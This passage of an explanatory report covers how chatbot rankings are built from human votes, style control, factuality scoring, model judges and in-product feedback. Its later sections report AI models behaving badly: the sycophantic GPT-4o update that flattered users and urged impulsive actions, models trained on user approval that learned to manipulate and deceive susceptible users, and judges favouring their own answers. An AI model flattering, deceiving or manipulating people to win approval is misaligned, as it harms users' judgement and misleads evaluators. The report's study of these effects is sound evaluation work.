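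This makes sense if people need some knowledge of their own to test an argument against. It is a problem for user ratings, because people often turn to a chatbot when they are unsure, and that is when the truth had almost no advantage. By the same estimate, even among people who were 90% sure of a correct answer, 60% gave it up. Of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence, 45% were wrong, although Jones and colleagues had picked questions that people tend to get wrong.

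These results probably exaggerate how often people miss ordinary errors. The assistant was allowed to lie and told to be as persuasive as possible, whereas a chatbot that gets a date wrong hasn't been told to defend it. Participants also earned nothing for being right. On the other hand, conversations in the first experiment averaged little more than a minute, and people who vote on a website for fun may not spend much longer.

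### Who catches errors

In the pooled data, people who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability knew more of the answers at the start, but they were no better at resisting the assistant. Few people rated themselves as advanced, so this is weak evidence of how a physicist would have responded. People who enjoy effortful thinking resisted somewhat better.

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and showed them a chatbot's answer to each. Three of the answers were right and three were wrong. One question asked which animals other than primates first recognised themselves in a mirror. The right answer was bottlenose dolphins, and the wrong one was Asian elephants, which passed the test five years later and became better known for it. To check the answers, participants could question the chatbot, search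 the web or use another AI tool, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

Whether people checked an answer depended much more on the person than on the question. Of the 199 participants, 82 looked at an ordinary website for every question and 63 never did. Whether the chatbot was right or wrong made no detectable difference to whether people checked.

When the chatbot was wrong, people were more likely to find the right answer if they knew more about how chatbots work or thought the question was too hard for the chatbot. They did worse if they trusted chatbots in general or felt familiar with the topic. A feeling of familiarity may lead someone to accept "Asian elephants" because they recognize the name.

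A typical increase in doubt multiplied a participant's odds of answering correctly by about 2.5 when the chatbot was wrong, but divided them by nearly 5 when it was right. An evaluator who recruited only sceptics would therefore catch more errors but also reject more correct answers. It is unclear whether doubt caused these differences, because Yazan and colleagues asked about it after people had answered each question. Some participants may have become doubtful because they had already found a page that contradicted the chatbot.

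The number of ordinary websites people visited to check answers did not predict whether they were right. People who consulted other AI tools did better overall, but this seems to reflect a difference between people, since the same person was no more accurate on questions where they used these tools more. Yazan and colleagues suggest that people took a single page that agreed with the chatbot as proof.

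Half of the participants used a warm chatbot, which gave the same facts as the neutral one but began with "Amazing question!", used emojis and ended by offering more help. Warmth roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with a wrong answer. Yazan and colleagues emphasise that the effect was significant only for wrong answers, but the estimate for right answers was nearly as large and just missed significance. The data fit the simpler view that warmth makes people agree more in either case, which does harm only when the chatbot is wrong.

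Even that may not hold everywhere. In *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), 407 people considered the budget for an imaginary city's flood barrier, then talked to an assistant that argued against the experts' recommendation. Warmth on its own made the assistant less persuasive. The budget had no correct answer, so the result is about persuasion rather than accuracy, but it is a reason to test a cue on the material that raters will see.

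### The planted-question test

All of these researchers knew the right answers before they asked anyone to judge. An evaluator can do the same by mixing questions with known answers in with the ordinary ones and showing raters a correct answer beside a wrong one. The main result is how often raters prefer the wrong answer.

A recruited panel suits this test better than an open arena. Visitors to an arena write their own prompts, and some would act on a false answer, such as a wrong drug dose. Panel members can agree in advance to see some false answers, and the evaluator can give them the correct answers at the end, as Jones and colleagues did.

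#### Writing the questions

The questions should resemble those that the chatbot's users ask, and each should have an answer that a single reliable page can confirm. Such questions are hard to find. Yazan and colleagues wanted to reuse Search Arena prompts on which visitors had rejected both answers, but newer models could answer most of them, so the researchers wrote five of their six questions themselves. One asked which country has the most forest per person. The answer was Suriname during the experiment but changed to Guyana soon afterwards. Another asked when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. France did so in 2009, but Estonia had created a legal basis for access in 2000, so someone who answers "2000" may have read a good source and interpreted the question a little loosely. Participants did worst on this question.

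For each question, the evaluator needs a correct answer and a wrong one that are otherwise as similar as possible. Yazan and colleagues ran the same chatbot repeatedly until it produced both, then trimmed them to a similar structure. Using a chatbot's own mistakes is better than inventing some, because an invented error may be too obvious or too subtle to represent the errors users see.

#### Measuring how often the wrong answer wins

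Suppose that raters notice the error in a share d of the battles and vote against it, and otherwise choose at random. The wrong answer then wins half of the remaining battles:

share won by the wrong answer = (1 − d) / 2

If the wrong answer wins 35% of decisive votes, d is 1 − 2 × 0.35, or 30%. Raters picked the right answer 65% of the time, but they could do so by noticing the error in only 30% of the battles. With 400 decisive votes, the margin of error is about 5 points for the 35% and 10 points for d. Spreading those votes over forty questions is better than over four, because some errors are much easier to see than others. Ties need a separate count, since a rater who calls a tie between a right and a wrong answer has also failed to pick the right one.

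Raters can also notice an error and vote for the answer anyway, perhaps because the rest of it was more useful. To distinguish these raters from those who missed the error, the evaluator can ask separately which answer they prefer and which is more accurate. If raters identify the wrong answer but still prefer it, better fact-checking won't change their votes.

It also helps to have some raters first answer the question themselves and say how sure they are. The results of Jones and colleagues suggest that the wrong answer will win more often among raters who were unsure. If most of the product's users would also be unsure, the figure for unsure raters is the one to use. The other raters should skip this step, because committing to an answer first may make people more critical than usual.

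#### Changing one cue

The next step is to add a cue, such as a list of links, to the wrong answer and show this version to other raters. Suppose the wrong answer's share of the votes rises from 35% to 45%. On Arena's scale, the right answer leads by about 108 points without the links and about 35 points with them, so the links cut its lead by 73 points, or about two thirds. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size requires about 375 decisive votes on each version.

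Other raters should see the links on the correct answer instead. If the correct answer gains about as much from them as the wrong one did, raters like links regardless of accuracy, and links will distort a ranking only if some chatbots use more of them than others. If the links help the wrong answer more, they are making raters miss errors they would otherwise have noticed.

Changing one cue at a time matters because cues tend to occur together. Longer answers usually have more links, so Search Arena's votes can't fully separate the effect of length from the effect of links. Even a careful experiment can combine cues. The warm chatbot that Yazan and colleagues tested had praise, emojis and an offer of further help, so their result doesn't show whether emojis alone would have had the same effect.

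#### Comparing raters

Finally, the evaluator can give the same battles to three groups: ordinary raters who vote as they normally would, ordinary raters with plenty of time and the relevant sources, and experts. Comparing the groups helps show why wrong answers win. The percentages below are invented examples of how often the wrong answer might win.

| Ordinary raters | Ordinary raters with time and sources | Experts | Likely explanation |
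|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 12% | 10% | Raters can find the errors but don't normally check |
| 40% | 37% | 10% | Finding the errors takes knowledge that sources don't easily supply |
| 40% | 38% | 38% | The answer key is wrong, or the errors don't matter much |
| 12% | 10% | 8% | The errors are easy to see |

If raters catch the errors when they have time and sources, the evaluator can pay them to check the answers. If only experts catch the errors, the evaluator should use experts for that subject and treat everyone else's votes as a measure of what people like.

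Letting the group with sources search the web may not be enough. Yazan and colleagues found that visiting more websites didn't help, and they cite five earlier experiments in which people who searched became more likely to rate false or misleading news articles as true. A relevant passage will help raters more than a search box. The people Warren and colleagues interviewed also preferred short excerpts to bare links, because excerpts took less effort to check.

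#### What a missed error does to a ranking

The test result also indicates how much of the difference in accuracy between two chatbots will show up in their scores. Suppose model A makes an error in 20% of its answers and model B in 5%, their errors are independent, and raters like the two equally in every other way. In 19% of battles, only B is right, and in 4%, only A is. If raters caught every error and the right answer always won these battles, B would win 57.5% of all battles and lead by about 53 Arena points. If the wrong answer wins 35% of these battles, as in the earlier example, B wins only 52.2% of all battles and leads by about 16 points.

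A model that makes four times as many errors would therefore be only slightly behind. On Search Arena, a typical gap in length went with an advantage of about 58 points for the longer answers. If the extra length causes people to vote for them, the less accurate model could overtake the other by writing more, without fixing any errors, unless the ranking formula corrects for length.

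## Adjusting scores for style and factual errors

A ranking formula can correct for length with an extra term that estimates how many votes longer answers attract. Arena's founders did this for length and formatting in August 2024 and called it style control. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains that they made the change because GPT-4o-mini ranked surprisingly high and Claude models ranked lower than people's experience of them suggested.

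### How style control works

The founders chose four features: the length of an answer and its numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. They measured length in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. For each feature, they expressed the gap between the two answers as a share of the total:

gap = (A's count − B's count) / (A's count + B's count)

An answer of 520 tokens against one of 500 gives a gap of 0.02, while 40 tokens against 20 gives 0.33, although the difference is 20 tokens both times. They then rescaled the gaps so that one unit is a typical gap, and added them to the Bradley-Terry model:

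log-odds that A wins = (A's strength − B's strength) + γ₁ × length gap + γ₂ × headings gap + γ₃ × lists gap + γ₄ × bold gap

Each γ (gamma) measures how strongly votes are associated with that feature, and the fit estimates the gammas and the models' strengths together. In 2024 the gamma was 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold.

Suppose A wins 60% of votes against B, a lead of 70 points. A's answers are usually 600 tokens long and B's 300, and the two models format their answers alike. If that is a typical gap in length, it accounts for 0.249 on the log-odds scale, or 43 points. That leaves A with a lead of 27 points, so the formula predicts that A would win about 54% of votes if both models wrote equally long answers.

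Style control lowered GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th and xAI's Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. The leader, a version of GPT-4o, stayed first. Style control has been the default view of Arena's leaderboard since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). In August 2025 Arena made an exception for Search Arena, setting that leaderboard to the ordinary formula because style seemed to affect votes differently when chatbots searched the web.

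The formula can separate length from strength because each model's answers vary in length. If models tend to win more often when they write more, the fit counts that advantage as an effect of length. But it applies the same correction to every model and every prompt. On compar:IA, the French government's arena, Zilinskas and colleagues found that a typical lead in length was associated with 45% higher odds of winning when answers were short and only 6% when they were long. A typical lead in bold text was associated with 15% higher odds on education and 64% on politics and government, although the estimates for smaller subjects are rough. A single correction will therefore be too strong for some battles and too weak for others.

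### What the adjusted score predicts

A style-controlled score predicts how people would vote if the two answers had the same length and formatting, which they often don't in real use. Huang, Wang and colleagues had ten AI agents each train the same base model into an assistant, then asked people to compare the results with NVIDIA's own version. In one set of 65 battles, people chose NVIDIA's version 39 times and the one trained by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 18 times. With style control, the two scored about the same, at 1,061 and 1,054 points.

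A company that planned to use either model unchanged would want to know that people preferred NVIDIA's by about two to one. The adjusted score is more useful to a company that will write its own instructions, because instructions can change an answer's length and layout much more easily than they can supply missing knowledge.

The corrections themselves vary from one set of votes to another. Huang, Wang and colleagues estimated them separately for two rounds of voting:

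| Feature | Arena, 2024 | RSI Arena, first round | RSI Arena, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.169 | 0.394 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.294 | 0.222 |
| Headings | 0.024 | −0.007 | 0.117 |
| Bold | 0.019 | 0.223 | −0.007 |

Chance explains some of this, since the two rounds had only 795 and 1,096 votes. Another cause is that long answers tend to have more lists and bold text, which makes it hard to separate the effect of each feature. Even in Arena's much larger dataset, the figure for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111 when LMSYS left length out. Evaluators should therefore estimate the corrections from the votes they are analyzing instead of using Arena's, and shouldn't rely much on the figure for any one feature.

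### Is good presentation a bias?

Headings help a reader find one step in a long set of instructions. If voters reward an answer for being easy to use, subtracting the effect of its headings makes the ranking worse. Arena now accepts much of this argument, and wrote in 2026 that rewarding style "is not an incorrect thing to do" because communicating well is part of a chatbot's job.

There is some evidence that voters care whether formatting suits the task. On compar:IA, code blocks, which set program code apart from the text, were associated with 13% higher odds of winning on coding requests and 6% lower odds on writing requests. People who simply liked the look of formatting would presumably have liked it for both kinds of request. But Zilinskas and colleagues sorted the requests by keyword and did not check whether the sorting was accurate, so this is only suggestive.

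They also tested this more directly by comparing compar:IA's rankings with seven benchmarks that have answer keys. If formatting only distracts voters, adjusting for it should bring the ranking closer to the benchmark results. On all seven, the adjusted ranking agreed slightly less well than the raw one. On the broadest, the Epoch Capabilities Index, the correlation for 38 models fell from 0.717 to 0.703. All seven differences were small enough to be chance, and a chatbot can be good at mathematics without being good at explaining a tenancy agreement. Still, the results don't support the idea that style control reveals which models are more capable.

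The choice of features can change the rankings a great deal. In July 2026, switching on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first on compar:IA's live leaderboard and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. In their own analysis, Zilinskas and colleagues also adjusted for vocabulary and sentence structure, and 36 of 116 models moved at least ten places. Answers with a more varied vocabulary won more often, but that may be part of writing well, and few people would want to deduct points for it. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended Arena's list to emojis and emotional tone, which are easier to regard as decoration. No statistical test can decide which features belong on the list. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side, so that readers can at least see which positions depend on the choice.

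### When length carries content

Length is harder to adjust for than formatting because longer answers often contain more information. Suppose voters care only about completeness, not length. Complete answers are longer, so longer answers win more often, and the formula gives length a positive weight. The adjustment then lowers the scores of the models that answered most completely. LMSYS acknowledged this possibility in 2024, giving the example of a reasoning question where a worked explanation makes an answer both longer and better.

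*RSI Arena* includes a case in which extra length probably helped. Between the two rounds, the agent running on DeepSeek's model retrained its assistant, and the median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508. Even with style control, the assistant's gap behind NVIDIA's version shrank from 207 points to 35. An answer of 61 tokens is about 45 words, so many of the early ones may have been too short to be useful. The correction for length may also have been too weak, since it was fitted to all the battles rather than to extreme cases like this one.

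Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, occasionally asks users of its chat application to compare answers. Its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) found that an answer 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time, while one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. The report describes a similar problem with loading time. Users tended to prefer the slower answer, and Scale AI suggests that they may associate a wait with careful thought. But some models are slow because they reason at length before answering, which can improve the answer. Correcting for loading time alone moved the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1 from second place to seventh, and the correction may have removed some of the benefit of its reasoning.

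Comparing models of similar strength doesn't solve the problem either. Liu (2026) analysed about 98,000 Arena battles and tried to predict the winner from 11 features such as word count and bold text, without using the meaning of the answers. Given one battle that the first answer won and one that it lost, the predictions ranked the win higher 65.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For models with similar win rates, the figure was 58.5%. These results don't show that formatting decides close contests or that the top of the leaderboard has become a beauty pageant, as Liu concludes. Two equally strong models will each give the better answer to some prompts, and that answer may also be longer or better organised. A figure of 58.5% also leaves most of the result unexplained.

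Changing one cue at a time, as in the planted-question test, can separate the effect of style from the effect of content. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting.

### Checking the claims themselves

Style control lowers the score of a long, well-formatted answer whether its claims are true or false. In July 2026 Arena added a ranking that checks for false claims. Readers can switch it on for the Text and Search leaderboards, but it is off by default.

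Arena picks battles at random, splits each answer into single claims, and keeps the claims that can be checked on the web. Search agents, which are AI models that look things up online, then estimate the probability that each claim is true. Arena adjusts these estimates using a set of carefully checked claims, so that about 80% of the claims rated 80% likely to be true should turn out to be true.

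The next step is to average the probabilities for each answer and turn the gap between the two averages into a result:

A's factuality result = 1 / (1 + e^(−(A's average − B's average) / T))

The result is a soft win, a number between 0 and 1 that increases with A's advantage. T determines how much a given gap counts, and Arena set it so that factuality results vary about as much as votes do. If T is 0.1 and the claims average 0.95 for A and 0.80 for B, A's result is 0.82.

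Arena then finds the one set of scores that best fits both the votes and the factuality results, by minimising

(1 − w) × misfit to the votes + w × misfit to the factuality results

along with a small penalty on extreme scores. The weight w is 25% by default. Suppose that A wins only 40% of votes against B but gets 0.82 for factuality in every battle. With just these two models, and ignoring the penalty, the best fit is the weighted average:

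0.75 × 40% + 0.25 × 82% = 50.5%

On votes alone, A trails by 70 points. With factuality included, the two models are level.

### Silence and opinions

An answer that makes no checkable claims can't be wrong, so Arena needed a rule for such answers. If neither answer in a battle makes a checkable claim, the battle counts only as a vote. If only one answer does, the factuality result is a tie when its claims are true on the whole and a loss for that answer when they are false on the whole. A model therefore never loses factuality points by declining to answer, and Arena relies on votes to penalise unhelpful models.

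Under this rule, a chatbot also scores no higher for giving correct information than for leaving it out. If one chatbot gives the right dose of a drug and the other only recommends seeing a doctor, they tie on factuality. Arena intends this because it wants the factuality part to measure the harm done by confident false statements.

Arena doesn't count opinions when it checks answers for factual errors. Its examples of claims it would skip include "The current president is doing a good job" and a view about which characters in a cartoon should have been a couple. It would check a claim about the president's age. It would also skip claims about a made-up boy in Kansas who is fascinated by UFOs, so a model isn't penalised for writing fiction. In a political answer, Arena would check the dates and figures but not the judgements based on them. An answer could therefore get a perfect result while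 mentioning only the facts that favour one side.

### What Arena found

Arena checked more than 2 million claims from about 130,000 Text Arena battles and 40,000 Search Arena battles. In text battles, 87% of the claims were true and answers averaged five claims each. In search battles, 89% were true and answers averaged nearly ten. If each claim independently had an 87% chance of being true, an answer with five claims would have about a 50% chance of containing at least one false claim. Errors probably cluster in certain answers, so the real share of answers with a false claim is likely to be lower, but false claims are still common enough to matter. Models were least accurate on legal and government topics.

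Models that people preferred were only slightly more factual than others. This fits the experiments in which readers missed most errors, but it doesn't prove that Arena's visitors miss them too, because votes also depend on tone, completeness and other things that make an answer useful.

Most of the best-liked models lost points as the factuality weight rose. Claude and Gemini models fell or stayed flat, while OpenAI's GPT and xAI's Grok models rose or stayed flat. Meta's muse-spark-1.1 and Baidu's ernie-5.1 fell sharply. OpenAI was the only company whose flagship models became steadily more factual as well as better liked. Google's most factual models were still the Gemini 2.5 models, although it had released newer ones.

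The general fall among the leaders is not strong evidence that they are inaccurate. Adding a second, weakly related measure to a ranking tends to lower the models at the top, because few of them are equally exceptional on both. Preference and factuality were still positively correlated, so the best-liked models were not less accurate than average. The differences between companies are more informative, because this effect alone wouldn't cause well-liked models from one company to rise and those from another to fall.

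### How far to trust the factuality score

The checker is made of AI models. Arena argues that models are increasingly better than people at checking facts, which is plausible for claims that someone can settle by reading several web pages. Adjusting the probabilities makes them right on average, but they could still be too low for specialised claims that few web pages mention, which would penalise models for giving expert detail. They could also be too high for errors that many websites repeat. Checking more claims would not fix either problem. An evaluator can look for both by giving the checker claims with known answers and counting its mistakes separately for each subject and each chatbot.

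The weight of 25% is a judgement. In the example of A and B, it determines who wins:

| Factuality weight | Combined result for A | A's lead in Arena points |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40.0% | −70 |
| 10% | 44.2% | −40 |
| 25% | 50.5% | +3 |
| 50% | 61.0% | +78 |
| 100% | 82.0% | +263 |

Arena says that with a 25% weight on factual accuracy, inaccurate models are "essentially unable" to reach the top, as are accurate models that people find unhelpful. That is a reasonable aim for a general ranking, but someone who wants help with wedding speeches may prefer a weight near zero, while a pharmacy would want a much higher one. Higher weights also tend to widen the confidence intervals, because Arena has checked fewer battles for factual errors than people have voted on. A buyer can compare the scores at several weights to see whether their preferred model stays ahead.

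A more serious weakness is that the average weights every claim equally. Suppose two answers about labetalol make ten claims each. The first gets only the dose wrong, while the second gets only the dates of two clinical trials wrong. If the checker labels every claim correctly with full confidence, the first answer averages 0.9 and the second 0.8, so the answer with the dangerous error scores higher.

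The average also rewards padding. An answer with one false claim out of five scores 0.8, but adding five easy true claims raises the score to 0.9 without correcting the error. The extra length may also win votes. For medical or legal uses, an evaluator could have experts grade how serious each error is, then report the share of answers that contain a serious one.

### Using only experts

Experts can catch errors that other raters miss, but counting only their votes may not be enough, because a rater needs to know the particular subject and take the time to check. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models compare answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

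That time is expensive. The Berkeley students who checked Arena's votes took three to five minutes per battle. At four minutes per vote and $100 an hour, each vote costs about $6.70. Establishing a 20-point lead takes at least 1,160 decisive votes, or about $7,700, and a 5-point lead at least 18,500, or about $123,000. An expert panel can therefore identify a clearly better model, but few organisations could afford to pay one to rank the top models in Arena's table.

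Arena's "Expert" leaderboard, launched in November 2025, covers the 5.5% of prompts that require the deepest and most specific reasoning. It counts the votes of everyone who submits such a prompt, whether or not they are experts. People who ask such questions are more likely to know the field, but a student can paste in a professor's exam question and vote on answers they can't follow. Arena also publishes rankings for eight occupational fields, including medicine and law, and these too are based on the prompt rather than the voter's qualifications.

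Raters may favour well-presented answers even in a specialised arena. *SciArena* (2025), which ranks models on open-ended questions about scientific literature, adds controls for style to its Bradley-Terry formula.

Experts also can't judge for users whether an answer meets the users' needs. For a leaflet on heart disease, for example, it makes sense to have a cardiologist check the claims and then have patients choose between the versions that pass.

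### Using models as judges

A model can judge thousands of battles overnight at low cost, and it can reproduce a human ranking quite well. *RSI Arena* compared the human ratings of its ten assistants with their scores on several tests. Scores on WildBench, a set of chat tasks that a model judges, had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the human ratings. Competition mathematics was a poor guide, since the assistant with the best score on one contest ranked eighth in the human ratings.

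Ten assistants are a small sample, and they varied widely in quality, which makes them easier to rank correctly. A judge that ranks them well may still fail to separate two leading models. Agreement with people is also weak evidence of accuracy if the judge shares their habits. In the same study, the longer answer won 72% of decisive human votes, so a judge that simply preferred long answers would have agreed with the voters fairly often. *Style Outweighs Substance* found that model judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of how well models behave.

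Model judges also favor their own answers, a bias that human voters can't have. Arena (2026) reported on 30 September that model judges choose their own answers 70% more often than humans choose them. For example, if people chose a model's answers in 40% of battles, that model acting as judge would choose them in 68%. A laboratory that used its own model as the judge could easily conclude that it had overtaken a competitor when users still preferred the competitor.

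Human votes are an imperfect standard for measuring a model judge's bias toward its own answers, because people miss errors. A judge may choose its own answer because it is correct, even if the voters didn't notice. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used tasks with checkable answers to separate justified preference from bias. Much of the preference was justified, since the strongest models often had the better answer. But when a strong model was wrong, it was more likely than a weaker one to prefer its own wrong answer.

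Poor judgement can look like favouritism too. A model that can't solve a problem may choose its own wrong answer because it can't tell which is right, and it might have chosen the same answer from any other model. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* tested for this by comparing how a judge votes on its own answers and on another model's answers to questions the judge gets wrong. Only 51% of the earlier examples of self-preference remained after this test.

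Arena's fact-checking system avoids part of this problem. Its search agent is a model that checks one claim at a time, so it has little chance to recognise its own tone or layout. The model could still accept a false claim that it would have made itself, unless the pages it finds contradict it.

An evaluator can measure self-preference with questions that have known answers. The evaluator gives the judge its own wrong answer beside another model's correct one, then gives the same pair to a second judge of similar ability. If the first judge picks the wrong answer 45% of the time and the second picks it 25% of the time, the 20-percentage-point difference is a rough estimate of the bias. A simple precaution is to use judges from several companies and discard each judge's verdicts on its own company's models.

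## Reading thumbs, complaints and other feedback inside products

A company whose chatbot is already in use can get ratings from its users without arranging battles or paying judges. But users react to only a few of the answers they read, so the company has to infer what they thought of the rest.

### What each signal can show

| Signal | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
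| Thumbs up or down | The user liked or disliked the answer | The user is reacting to the product, or to a refusal that was correct |
| Written complaint | What the user thinks went wrong | The user is mistaken |
| Retry | The first answer wasn't good enough | The user wants several options, such as a second slogan |
| Edit | Which words the user rejected | The user is adding personal details |
| Follow-up correction | The chatbot made a mistake or misread the request | The user left something out, or had a change of mind |
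| Abandoned session | The user gave up | The user got what they needed |

An abandoned session is the hardest of these to interpret. Someone who asks how long to boil an egg will leave after a good answer, and may well leave after a bad one. Edits are more informative, but a company sees only those made inside its product, so it misses the changes when a user copies a letter into an email program and rewrites half of it there.

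Only 1% to 3% of users give feedback such as a thumbs up or down, according to earlier research cited in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026). The share of answers that get a thumb is probably lower still, since few of those users rate everything they read. To learn from people who don't click, researchers in the same study trained a classifier to predict from mouse movements which answers people preferred. Eye tracking helped when the answers were short. They then trained models to write the kind of answer people point at, and human annotators gave those models higher scores. The method is promising, but people may point at a sentence because it confuses them, and many would object to a company recording their mouse movements without asking.

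Users also give feedback in what they type next. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) labelled such comments by hand in two public collections of conversations. In one of them, WildChat, it found roughly 200 comments in 34 conversations, or about six per conversation. Comments therefore seem much more common than clicks, at least in long conversations like these. The researchers consider the comments useful for understanding users but noisy for training. They also examined whether bad prompts or refusals, rather than bad answers, could explain the negative comments. This matters because users may complain when a chatbot correctly refuses a request, such as one for help forging a prescription.

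### How the worse model gets the better score

Suppose a company tries two models on 10,000 answers each. Model A satisfies 90% of users and model B satisfies 85%. Dissatisfied users click thumbs down 5% of the time with either model. Satisfied users click thumbs up 1% of the time with A but 2% of the time with B, perhaps because B ends its answers with "I hope this helps!"

| | Model A | Model B |
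|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 9,000 | 8,500 |
| Thumbs up | 90 | 170 |
| Dissatisfied users | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Thumbs down | 50 | 75 |
| Approval among those who clicked | 64% | 69% |

Both approval figures are far too low, because unhappy users click more often, and the worse model comes out ahead. Statisticians call this response bias. Its size follows from a simple formula:

odds of approval = odds of satisfaction × (click rate of satisfied users / click rate of dissatisfied users)

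For A, the odds of satisfaction are 9 to 1 and the ratio of click rates is 1/5, so the odds of approval are 1.8 to 1, or 64%. For B, the odds of approval are 5.67 × 2/5, or about 2.27 to 1, which is 69%. If B's satisfied users had clicked only 1% of the time, its approval would have been 53% and the company would have ranked the models correctly. Thumbs can therefore show which of two models people like more if the ratio of click rates is the same for both, but the company needs to know that ratio to work out what share of users either model satisfies.

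Collecting more clicks would make the mistake worse. With 140 clicks for A and 245 for B, the 5-point gap has a margin of error of about 10 points, so a careful analyst would call the result inconclusive. With a million answers from each model, the margin would shrink to about 1 point, and the analyst would be confident that B was better.

Users clicked on 1.4% of A's answers and 2.45% of B's, a difference large enough that the analyst should ask what changed. But a worse model also gets more clicks because it annoys more people, so the analyst can't identify the cause from the click rates alone. If the company assumes nothing about the users who stayed silent, it can conclude from A's 140 clicks only that A satisfied between 0.9% and 99.5% of all its users.

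### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Clicks can do more damage when a company also trains its chatbot on them. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

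OpenAI trains its models partly by having them write responses, scoring these with several reward signals, and making high-scoring responses more likely. The signals measure whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful, and whether users like it, among other things. The April update added a signal based on thumbs up and thumbs down in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

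Adding thumbs ratings to the training signal can lead a model to flatter users more. In an invented example, an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on thumbs, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. If thumbs count for 10% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 0.77 to 0.72. If they count for 30%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.76 to 0.71, and training will produce more answers like it.

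Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual automated tests and gave the new version to a small number of users. It compared versions on thumbs, side-by-side preferences and how people used the product. The automated tests generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed that risk for some time but had no test for it in its release process. It chose the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, which it later described as "the wrong call".

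The user trial was a poor safeguard because it counted the same kind of clicks that had helped train the model. If people click thumbs up for flattery, training on those clicks makes the model more flattering, and the model then scores better on a test based on thumbs.

By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had concluded that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It later promised to add tests for sycophancy, to allow behaviour problems to block a release even when user trials look good, and to take testers' impressions more seriously. It also planned to let users opt in to trying some models before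 release and giving feedback.

Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction may not be enough, because some people may keep enjoying flattery for months. Letting testers block a release seems more useful, since only they noticed anything wrong beforehand. It is still uncertain how much the thumbs ratings contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once, gave no figures for the effect of each, and described its explanation as an early assessment.

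Williams and colleagues had already found a more extreme form of the problem in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained models on the approval of simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate and deceive those users. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible, the models learned to target them and behave normally with everyone else. Harm to so few people would barely change an average rating. The simulated users may have been easier to manipulate than real ones, so the experiment shows a risk of this kind of training but doesn't estimate how often products manipulate users.

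### Do people rate flattery more highly?

Several experiments since then have tested real people. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 804 people read about a quarrel and an AI model's response to it, and had another 800 discuss a quarrel of their own with a model for eight rounds. Participants were randomly assigned to see responses that either endorsed the user's behaviour or did not. In both experiments, people rated the endorsing responses about 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

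The ratings did not show how the responses affected people's judgement. After discussing their own quarrel with the endorsing model, participants felt more in the right by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. A company that tracked only quality, trust and return visits would have seen all three improve.

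Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. One was instructed to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful, one to be mildly agreeable, and one to be strongly agreeable. The fourth had no special instructions. The researchers first asked each version factual questions and repeatedly challenged its answers. Then 200 Americans discussed social media moderation, the four-day week and a ban on single-use plastics with one of the versions, and rated it on five-point scales.

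| Version | Correct after repeated challenges | Respect, compared with the accuracy-first version | Satisfaction, compared with the accuracy-first version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% | 0 | 0 |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly agreeable | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly agreeable | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

People liked the accuracy-first version least, but did not rate either agreeable version significantly higher than the ordinary one. About 50 people per version may have been too few to detect differences of two or three tenths of a point, or the lack of a difference may be because the ordinary model was already quite sycophantic. When users stated a view on a question about language research, it agreed with them 71.7% of the time, compared with 50% for a neutral model.

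The table doesn't prove that people prefer wrong answers, because participants never saw the factual questions and the topics they discussed have no correct answer. The instructions also changed the model's tone, not only its willingness to disagree, so people may have disliked the tone rather than the disagreement. In a second study, 198 people wrote emails with feedback from one of the four versions, and the quality of the final emails did not differ significantly. The emails were simple complaints about headphones and noisy neighbours, so honest criticism may have had little to improve.

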